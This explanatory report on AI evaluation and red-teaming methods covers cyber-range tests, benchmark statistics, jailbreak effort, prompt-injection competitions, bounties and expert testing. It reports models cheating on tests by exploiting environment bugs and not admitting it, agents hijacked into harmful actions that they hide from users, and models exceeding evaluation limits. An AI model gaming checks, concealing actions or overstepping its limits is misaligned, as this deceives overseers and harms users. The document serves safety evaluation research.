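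UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a capability test on "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a practice network built for attacking) that simulates a corporate network. The range has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

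It is tempting to say that the success rate doubled between checkpoints. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed success rate r in n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of about 11% to 60% for 3 of 10, and about 31% to 83% for 6 of 10. The ranges overlap heavily, which doesn't prove that there was no change, but a direct comparison (Fisher's exact test) also gives little evidence of one. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, the institute would need roughly 42 runs of each checkpoint. That would be expensive, because it allows up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per run.

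Other evidence for improvement is stronger than the doubling. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. Counting steps helps too, because it includes progress made in unfinished runs. On "The Last Ones", the first Mythos checkpoint completed an average of 22 of 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. But the steps are not equally hard, so six extra steps could mean a little progress or a lot.

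A single genuine completion still shows that a model can carry out such an attack, so ten runs were plenty for a government that only wants to know whether it can. If all ten had failed, the true success rate could still have been as high as about 26%.

None of these intervals accounts for differences between the range and a real company's network. AISI notes that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalties for actions that would set off alarms. It therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks to which someone has already given it access, but declines to say how the model would do against a well-defended one. That seems right, because a thousand more runs on the same range would narrow the interval without answering that question.

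### From one test to others like it

A score on a test made of many questions or tasks can also be ambiguous. It can measure how well a model does on that particular list, or estimate how well it would do on everything that could have been on the list. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Evaluators often publish one percentage without saying which they mean.

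The two have different uncertainties. Suppose a test has n questions, chosen at random from a much larger pool, and the model tries each one m times. Let B be the variance in the model's success rate between questions, and W the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. In the simplest case, the squared standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: W / nm

generalized accuracy: B / n + W / nm

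If a model always answers the same 50 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 50, its benchmark accuracy is 50% with no uncertainty, since repeating the test would give the same result. But a different hundred questions might have included 45 or 58 that it could answer, so its generalized accuracy is 50% plus or minus about 10 points. Shrinking that margin requires new questions rather than more runs of the same ones.

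NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, gives an example using data from 22 leading language models. On one science benchmark, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the exact questions in the test) but not in generalized accuracy (accuracy on science questions in general). A buyer who wanted one of those models for science questions in general would have had no clear winner, even though the two models' test scores differed significantly.

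The main technical proposal is to use generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a basic version, each language model has an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance p of a correct answer follows from the gap between them:

log[p / (1 − p)] = ability − difficulty

If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, p is about 73%, and if it falls short by 1, p is about 27%. The statistician estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from every language model's results on every question. Because the method pools information, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did. However, it requires more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

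Two by-products would be useful in security work. One is the split between B and W. A set of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but results varied more from question to question on one task and more between repeated answers to the same question on the other. If the questions were attack goals, the first pattern would point to specific topics that need repair, and the second would mean that an attacker should keep trying. The other by-product is the list of difficulties, which can expose faulty items. On the science benchmark, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the language models.

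Keller and colleagues demonstrated all this on three general benchmarks, none of which tests security, so their results don't automatically apply to security evaluations. Generalized accuracy assumes that future questions will resemble a random draw from the same pool. An attacker instead looks for the weakest point and keeps attacking it, so an average over similar goals may be the wrong quantity to measure, even if the estimate is precise.

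### One model, three time horizons

The choice of scoring rule can affect a result far more than sampling error does. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests AI models, encountered this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds where it crosses 50%.

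GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. It calculated the model's time horizon under three different rules for scoring cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
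|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The largest of the three estimates is more than 20 times the smallest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR considers none of them a robust measurement.

Each rule for scoring cheating has a sensible argument against it. Counting an attempt that involved cheating as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Finding and exploiting a bug in a test environment is also a hacking skill, so an attempt that fails as a software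 task might be an alarming result in a cyber evaluation.

Cheating also affects cyber tests. UK AISI reports that every model it has checked for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of test runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). Cheating at this level distorts a plain success rate moderately. If a model succeeds honestly in 50% of runs and gets the answer by cheating in another 14%, its score is 50% if the cheating runs count as failures, 58% if they are excluded, and 64% if they count as successes. Time horizons are much more fragile because the top of the curve depends on a few long tasks. Changing a few of those results can move the crossing point a long way, or push it past the longest task in the test,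 where the curve is extrapolated.

UK AISI has nearly reached that point with its own time horizons. Only six of its short cyber tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview succeeded on all six every time, and GPT-5.5 did so on five, even though AISI had deliberately set a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon.

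The token limit also affects the score. The institute uses a fixed, low limit so that models from different years can be compared, but a well-funded attacker has no reason to stay within it. On the network range, models were still making progress when they reached 100 million tokens. The software around a model affects the score too. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests up to late 2025, describes an improved set of tools and instructions that let a model reach the same 25% success rate on cyber tasks with about 13% of the tokens. A capability score therefore applies to a model used with a particular token limit and set of tools.

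This applies to trends as much as to single scores. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0. The evidence for rapid growth looks solid, but the exact rate is less certain because it is based on a small number of models and mostly on experts' guesses of how long each task would take. The institute has timed humans on just over a third of the tasks.

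METR still had to say whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's frontier safety framework, and it concluded that the model had not. The time horizon was supposed to inform this decision, but it had failed as a measure, so METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using judgement in this way was reasonable, but it gives up the main advantage of a numerical trigger.

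### Measuring the attacker's effort

Success rates are useless for ranking safeguards when skilled attackers always succeed. By the time of its trends report, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so every system scored the same on that measure. Evaluators can instead measure how much effort the attackers needed.

The report compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For each system, an expert tried to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. Both jailbreaks achieved similarly high rates of compliance, so the two systems' attack success rates (ASRs) would have been almost the same.

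The effort an attacker needs to break a model has advantages as a measure of security. It is easy to relate to a threat model, which already includes the attacker's skill and time, and it remains meaningful when every attack eventually succeeds. Developers can also try to increase the effort required, whereas nobody knows how to make a model that can't be broken.

The 40-fold figure is still weak evidence about safeguards in general. AISI gives a single time for each system, with no interval. Suppose each time came from one search, and an expert who hasn't yet found a jailbreak is equally likely to find one in any given minute. Search times would then vary so much by luck that an observed ratio of 42 (7 hours against 10 minutes) would be compatible at 95% confidence with a true ratio anywhere from just over 1 to about 1,600. Real searches are probably less random than this, but two data points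 are too few to estimate how much less.

The recorded times also measured different things in the two tests. In the first, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes leave out whatever time its discoverer had spent. In the second, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. Hours of expert effort are best understood as the time the first attacker needs, because once someone publishes the jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only 10 minutes.

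How long an attack takes also depends on the tester's skill, which changes. Experts learn from each system they break, and their tools improve. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A test that took an expert 7 hours before then might take less now, although the system hasn't changed. A team could correct for this by attacking an old system again each time it tests a new one, as long as nobody on the team remembers how they broke it. AISI expects novices to need far longer than its experts, but the expert times don't show how much longer.

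The result also depends on which systems and topics are tested. The same report found that two recent models from different providers required very different amounts of expert time for the same type of request, and that a single model could be much easier to break outside biology. It also warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because the measure does not assess whether the answers were correct or whether a novice could use them.

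The public announcement left out much of this. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the change as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, though it added that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied between companies. The figure describes one pair of systems and the type of misuse that companies defend against most heavily, but a reader would naturally take it as a general rate of progress.

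### What to publish with a score

Suppose that participants in Ruiz's test of the retailer's agent achieved 4 of 200 goals, an ASR of 2%, and that the product managers' ceiling was 3%. The estimate is under the ceiling, but the Wilson interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%, so the test can't rule out a true rate above 3%. The product managers should have decided beforehand whether the estimate or the top of the interval had to stay under 3%. Under the stricter rule, the agent would have passed only if participants had achieved at most one of the 200 goals.

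The interval is also valid only if the 200 goals are a random sample of what fraudsters want. If Ruiz wrote down the goals that came to mind, she should say so and claim only that the rate applies to her list. She should also let an independent reader see the list, since someone who finds that 150 of the goals are trivial will draw a different conclusion from the same 2%. A separate count for each level of severity would solve much of this problem, and the Princeton researchers recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the spread of severity alongside any average.

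Ruiz could also publish the ASR after one, ten and a hundred tries, since a single ASR uses the same value of K for every reader. Readers who expect persistent attackers could then use the rate after a hundred tries, and those whose systems lock accounts quickly could use the rate after one. She should report the version, settings and access with a score, as she would in a written finding, along with any limits on time or tokens. If an AI agent carried out the attacks, she would also need a rule for handling cheating and, if the choice of rule affects the rate, the rate under each alternative.

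Checking the judge takes little work when successes are rare. People can read all four transcripts that Ruiz's program counted as successes. They should also read a random sample of the ones it rejected, because the total leaves out any account takeover the program missed. If Ruiz wants to compare two agents, she has to do both checks for each.

An evaluator should keep a record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from the published code, and that a bad comparison usually can't be fixed afterwards without very detailed logs. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing data weren't enough.

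Even with all of this, 2% would be the rate that Ruiz's participants achieved. A threat model includes the attacker's skill, and Ruiz may have only a vague idea of how skilled her participants were because she let in anyone who registered.

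## What does crowdsourced testing find, and what does it miss?

Like Ruiz, most organisers of crowdsourced tests know little about their participants' skill. But they do choose whom to admit, what to pay for and who judges the results, and these choices differ between the four common kinds of crowdsourced testing.

| Kind | Who takes part | What earns money | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid crowd work | Workers from online job platforms | Time spent or tasks completed | The workers themselves or other raters |
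| Public event | Anyone who attends | Usually nothing, apart from a few prizes | The organisers or the developer's staff |
| Prize competition | Anyone who registers | Valid successes, often with extra for speed or being first | Programs and AI models, with people hearing appeals |
| Bounty | Anyone, or applicants the developer accepts | A result that meets the published rules | Usually the developer that pays |

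Real exercises often combine these approaches. A public event may offer bounties, and some bounty programs now accept only vetted applicants, which makes them more like expert teams.

### From single prompts to flaw reports

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), the best-known study of paid crowd workers, describes how about 300 workers made 38,961 attacks on language models of several sizes and types. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated how well the attack had worked. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. Roughly 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks, and later exercises show a similar imbalance, even though the models in this study are long obsolete.

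The organisers of a testing event at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023 reported that 2,244 people took 50-minute turns at laptops, attempting 21 challenges against eight companies' models. Participants held 17,469 conversations, and judges accepted about 15% of them as successes. The event showed that people with little preparation could make the models of that time misbehave, but few participants had time to check whether a failure was a fluke.

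At the 2024 event, participants had to submit documented flaw reports instead of one-off prompts. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a model that screens out harmful requests and answers. The organisers published documentation that deliberately made unachievable claims about the system, and participants tried to show that a claim was false. Each report had to include prompts, outputs and an argument linking them to the documentation. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes judged whether each flaw mattered, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the documentation. Participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

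The panel wanted evidence of systematic failure, because one bad answer doesn't disprove a claim about how a model usually behaves. Many participants came from computer security, where a single working attack is normally enough, and they sent in single jailbreaks. During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. This encouraged people to mass-produce jailbreaks, so by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. The change frustrated one security engineer, who then learned to build systematic cases and earned $2,350, nearly a third of the total paid.

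The reports revealed problems that nobody had asked about. While reviewing them, the panel found that the event's version of WildGuard was more permissive than expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to try again and refuse, but this didn't guarantee a refusal. Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, which its documentation seemed to support, but some of the advice was wrong. The developers responded by ruling out legal advice in the documentation. McGregor and colleagues say that this makes harm much less likely among responsible users, but it doesn't help people who don't read the documentation.

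### Competitions against AI agents

Public competitions have since become larger and more regular. Gray Swan, a company that runs an online platform for attacking AI systems, held one in March and April 2025, with UK AISI and several developers as sponsors. Zou and colleagues report that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. Participants tried to make the agents break their stated policies in 44 simulated settings with fake tools and data. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every type of target behaviour.

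The $171,800 prize pool rewarded the total number of successes, speed and the first success against a target. AI judges made the initial decisions, and human experts could review appeals.

A successor competition in late 2025 covered only agent hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. Without exact duplicates, the data contained 271,588 attempts, of which participants submitted 67,634 for judging. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges to count as a success. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI model checked whether the agent's reply concealed the action from the user. The judges accepted 8,648 attacks.

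Participants succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran five more rounds of the competition between early 2026 and August, and a three-week bounty on agent hijacking was under way in November.

Competitions are particularly good at finding attacks that work across many scenarios and models. One participant in the 2025 successor wrote 63 closely related attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus 4.5. So a developer can learn a lot from attacks on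 a competitor's stronger model, and may learn more from one success against a hard target than from hundreds against an easy one.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives another reason to hold these events: participants adapt their attacks to each target, as real attackers do.

### Why successes are not a rate of harm

Even the basic success rate depends on what the organisers count. In the late-2025 competition, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of the attacks that participants chose to submit. In the earlier competition, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7% because they divide by user sessions.

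The definition of success matters just as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its published success rate was roughly half that because the competition counted an attack only if the agent also concealed what it had done. That rule is sensible for studying hidden attacks, but our retailer would lose money on a fraudulent refund even if its agent reported the refund honestly.

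Participants also select themselves. People who enjoy this kind of puzzle, have free time and think they can win are more likely to enter, and they choose which targets to attack. Gray Swan hid the models' names and gave each participant a different default model, which stopped people from singling out a famous company, but it couldn't make them spend equal effort on every scenario. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

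Prize rules also affect where testers put their effort, as the many $50 jailbreaks at DEF CON showed. Paying for the number of successes encourages testers to choose easy targets and submit small variations on a working method. Paying only for the first success favours speed, and participants may stop once someone else has won. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI's bug bounty programme now offers up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings. That is more than three times the top reward in its separate biology bounty, so a tester with both security and biology skills has good reason to look for security bugs instead.

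Instructions may have a similar effect. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted the instructions from five real exercises with human testers into 45 versions, gave them to an AI attacker and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the harm either very broadly or very precisely than when they were in between. They also tended to succeed more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined harm. People may not react as the AI attacker did, so this is only indirect evidence about crowds, but it is still a good reason for organisers to publish their instructions, especially since Ganguli and colleagues' workers were told little more than to make the AI behave badly.

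Attempts in a competition aren't independent. Participants reuse methods that have worked, and they can copy an attack that succeeded on one model to another. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve this, because an attack with one word changed counts as new. Models added late can also score worse, because participants have had weeks to practise and can reuse earlier attacks. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the success rate against OpenAI's o3.

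Statisticians adjust for this kind of dependence by calculating an effective sample size. If each participant makes m attempts, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts by the same person, then n attempts carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The late-2025 competition had an average of 585 attempts per participant. With a modest correlation of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, its 271,588 attempts would be worth only about 9,000. The margin of error on the overall success rate of 3.2% would grow from 0.07 percentage points to about 0.36. The true loss is probably larger, because a few people made far more attempts than the rest and participants may also have copied each other.

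Such adjustments wouldn't erase the gap between 0.5% and 8.5%. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and the models' ranking stayed largely stable throughout the competition. But small differences, such as 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 against 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, warrant more caution.

These rates don't measure the chance that a real agent will cause harm. Participants could read the conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action to trigger, while a criminal would often have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. This is reasonable for attackers like the participants, but an attacker with more skill, or with more to gain than a share of $40,000, might do better. Real harm also depends on how many people attack deployed agents and how much damage each successful attack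 does, which a competition doesn't measure.

### When nobody wins a bounty

Many bounties on safeguards pay only for a universal jailbreak, so they can end without a winner. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. In one, a two-month bounty, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

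Anthropic held a public demonstration of an improved version in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day demonstration would have ended without a winner, like the earlier bounty. Four entrants got past all eight in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

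The earlier result rules out fairly little, for the same reason that 300 failed tries can't rule out an attack that works 1% of the time. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, 3,000 hours without a winner is still compatible with a rate of one every 1,000 hours. Testers in the demonstration found one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a bounty with 3,000 hours of work would have a 44% chance of ending without a winner (e^(−3,000/3,700)). The two results therefore don't show that the prototype was stronger than its successor.

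A bounty with no winner shows that these participants, with their time and tools, didn't submit a result that met the rules. That is useful evidence if many of them were capable and wanted the prize. It is much weaker evidence about what people who never entered could do, and it can't show whether someone found a jailbreak and kept it.

The winning condition can also hide serious failures. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic had a good reason to focus on universal jailbreaks, since an attacker could reuse one at every step of a long project. But some attackers might need only one answer, so publishing how many questions each participant got through would help. Anthropic partly did this for the demonstration, with a chart of how many people passed each level.

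Judging errors affect bounties as well. Anthropic's automated grader declined to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions, and it regraded the work of two people who had stopped one question short of the end. Even a small error rate matters when a handful of entries decide the result. The grader also made the attackers' job easier because its feedback showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas it could update them during a real attack.

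OpenAI has run similar bounties on biological misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. The second prize partly addresses Willison's objection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions from ten to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a continuing private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants state their affiliation and experience, and accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement.

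The July announcement gives no number of participants, attempts or winners, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI raised the reward because nobody had won or because it wanted to attract better testers. Anthropic has also restricted access. The bounty it launched in May 2025 on the filters protecting Claude Opus 4 was invitation-only, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Vetting makes sense for dangerous subjects, but the developer then chooses the testers, judges their results and decides what to publish.

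### The case for public participation

Uneven effort and uncertain rates matter less if a public test is meant to let more people decide what counts as a failure. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) studied this aim in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, through 26 interviews and observation at three public red-teaming events. They ask whose interests red teaming protects, who gets to define problematic behaviour, and whether red teaming protects the public or uses the public as a resource.

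One argument for including outsiders in testing is practical. They use systems in ways that a developer's staff may not imagine, as when a DEF CON participant asked OLMo for legal advice. The other argument is about fairness. If a company alone decides what counts as harm, the people its product may hurt have no say in what it tests.

In the Google DeepMind study discussed earlier, belonging to a targeted group affected how people rated hate speech but did not clearly affect how well they attacked the model. This suggests that members of targeted groups should help write the rules and judge the outputs. It gives less support to the idea that they need to carry out the attacks.

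Public events often don't represent the public well. At DEF CON in 2024, most submissions tried to get around safeguards, as one would expect at a hacker conference. McGregor and colleagues think their panel could handle all the reports partly because the participants had similar backgrounds. A crowd of patients, teachers and benefit claimants would have raised a wider range of problems, and the panel would have needed more kinds of expertise to judge them.

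### Sorting reports and keeping secrets

Critics of open testing say that most of its results are of little use. At DEF CON in 2024, the panel sent most reports back at the first review stage because the reported flaws weren't significant. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. Some decisions required knowledge of law or chemistry, and others depended on culture, such as whether a picture of a religious figure was harmful. Spot checks found several reports whose claims didn't match their data.

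Organisers can reduce the work of reviewing submissions. McGregor and colleagues recommend running the easiest checks first, providing examples of good reports, and using a reputation system to screen out people who repeatedly submit bad work. Complete logs also help, because they stop participants from presenting only the cases where the model failed. A program can often check whether an agent took a forbidden action, which is how Gray Swan could handle tens of thousands of submissions. Where a developer lacks the expertise to judge reports about a particular use, McGregor and colleagues suggest it consider prohibiting that use.

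But a reputation system favours people who already know how to write reports, so it may exclude the newcomers whom supporters of public participation most want to include.

Crowdsourced testing is harder to run safely on dangerous subjects. An open biology test could teach participants how to defeat safeguards, and a grader that confirms correct answers could help someone identify useful instructions. Organisers can limit the risk by vetting participants, or by using harmless questions that the safeguards treat as forbidden. They can also share results selectively. After the late-2025 competition, each developer received the attacks on its own models, while UK AISI and CAISI received everything. The organisers published only 95 attacks, each of which had worked on an open model but on none of the closed ones. Selective sharing is better than complete secrecy because someone other than the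 developer can still check the results.

### Pay and harm to testers

Bounties and competitions can get a large amount of work for little money. Anthropic paid $55,000 for attacks on its February 2025 demonstration. That is about $15 an hour over 3,700 hours, but all of it went to the four successful entries. The two-day DEF CON event in 2024 paid an average of about $15 per participant. The 2025 agent competition and its successor each offered a prize pool worth around $86 per participant, and the rules concentrated the money on the most successful.

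Defenders of prizes reply that people enter voluntarily, many of them for enjoyment, reputation or practice. This is a fair answer for a hobbyist who spends an evening on a puzzle. It is weaker when a developer relies on the results as evidence that its product is safe, because the developer then gets safety work without paying most of the people who did it. A flat participation fee, with bonuses for findings, would be fairer. Unlike a pure prize, it would also pay people who test thoroughly and report that they found nothing.

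*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem (2024)* argues that researchers should study red teaming as a form of labour, and that the public knows very little about how people do it. Part of the concern is testers' mental health, because they may spend hours imagining abuse and reading what a model produces in response. Content moderators do comparable work, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health.

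It isn't clear how often red teaming causes similar harm. Ganguli and colleagues warned workers about upsetting content and encouraged them to stay within their own limits. Most workers who answered a survey said they had enjoyed the task, but people who found it distressing may have left early or ignored the survey. Organisers can offer professional support, limit testers' hours on disturbing material and let them choose their topics. These measures are easier to provide for paid staff than for thousands of strangers who attack a model from home, and the organisers of an open event may never find out who was harmed.

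### Legal protection for good-faith testers

People who enter an official competition have permission to attack the system, but those who test a public chatbot independently may not. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits access to a computer without authorisation, and it long predates systems that people can manipulate through conversation. In a 2024 paper, Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar examined whether telling a model to ignore its safety instructions could violate the act. Testers also risk breaking a company's terms of use, and the company can close their accounts.

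A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two such promises. A legal safe harbour would protect testers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. Legal protection alone isn't enough, because a developer could still stop a study by closing the researcher's account.

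Testers have only patchy legal protection. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research, but this doesn't prevent companies from suing. The policy covers work on security flaws, which may not include testing for biased answers or dangerous advice. In 2024, US copyright officials declined to create an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems.

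Developers worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. A safe harbour can address much of this risk by requiring testers to use their own accounts or dummy data, avoid harming other people, report serious flaws privately first and give the developer time to fix them. A developer could also register testers in advance, as long as someone independent can review rejections. Otherwise, the developer could use registration to keep out its critics.

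McGregor and colleagues want testers to be protected even where a developer has no reporting programme. They point out that hackers and software companies took decades to build a productive relationship, and hope AI developers can avoid repeating the early hostility. Official bounties don't remove the need for this protection, because they cover only the targets a developer selects and may restrict what testers can say. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty placed every prompt, answer and finding under a non-disclosure agreement, so a participant who found a serious flaw couldn't have warned the public without OpenAI's consent.

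## What do expert teams add, and how do they compare with crowds and automated testers?

Expert testers have the developer's permission, and they often see parts of the system that outsiders can't. People who attack a public chatbot without permission risk a lawsuit or a closed account. Developers turned to expert testers as they began to worry about more serious harm. Anthropic's early published studies relied on crowd workers, but its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) is about risks to national security.

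### Choosing and briefing the team

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI organizes testing by outside experts. Its staff first choose the areas to test, because they have seen early results and know which new abilities to expect. For each area, they ask what the risk is, who might suffer and who or what would cause the harm. Then they look for testers. For GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, it was more interested in people who understood misleading and biased images.

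The testers need to be able to add or narrow areas later, because the staff's first guesses determine who gets invited. If Holm had hired only specialists in hijacking agents, her team might have taken over an account without noticing that the retailer's agent refunds goods nobody has returned. A specialist in retail fraud would probably have checked refunds first.

Knowing how to break an AI system and knowing a dangerous field are different skills, and few people have both. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes one solution, working with outside organisations that know the subject, such as Thorn on child safety and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on elections. UK AISI had both skills in one team when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

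A briefing for testers covers what the model can do, its safeguards, which risks matter most and how to record results. In exploratory work, OpenAI leaves the rest to the testers, while in structured work it also sets the threat models. Testers who can access the model through code can automate their attacks, while those who use the ordinary product see what customers will see.

Testing practice varies widely. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods, and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Instructions for human testers usually began with an objective and often listed prohibited actions.

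### Versions with and without safeguards

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access, with different trade-offs.

| Version the testers get | What they can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | What the model can do before anyone restrains it | It is harder to use and may not show the model's full ability |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards, such as trained refusals | Whether those safeguards work | Other layers of protection are missing |
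| Unreleased model with filters as well | Whether the layers work together | Account monitoring and enforcement may be missing |
| Released product | How safe the system is in normal use | The public already has it |

OpenAI separates capability tests from safeguard tests. Subject specialists use a model directly and report on its abilities in structured surveys, while red teams stress-test particular safeguards.

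For its biology work with OpenAI, UK AISI had access to versions of the models with some guardrails removed, prototypes of the safeguards and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off individual protections on request or for particular tests. Switching off individual protections is especially useful because, when a layered system blocks an attack, testers otherwise can't tell whether one layer stopped it or all of them would have.

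Real attackers don't have this access, so a quick success by such a team doesn't show that an outsider would succeed as quickly. But outsiders have as long as they like and can learn about safeguards by trial and error. Inside access lets a team find within weeks some of the weaknesses that outsiders might find eventually. Hours of expert effort are therefore comparable only between teams that had the same access.

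Testing models with lowered safeguards has its own dangers. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended limits of a cyber evaluation. Some of these evaluations deliberately lower safeguards to measure what models can do. OpenAI also said it will recommend security controls to partners who run higher-risk tests. A small evaluator that wants deep access may therefore need secure facilities as well as skilled testers.

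### Five weeks of testing on GPT-5.6

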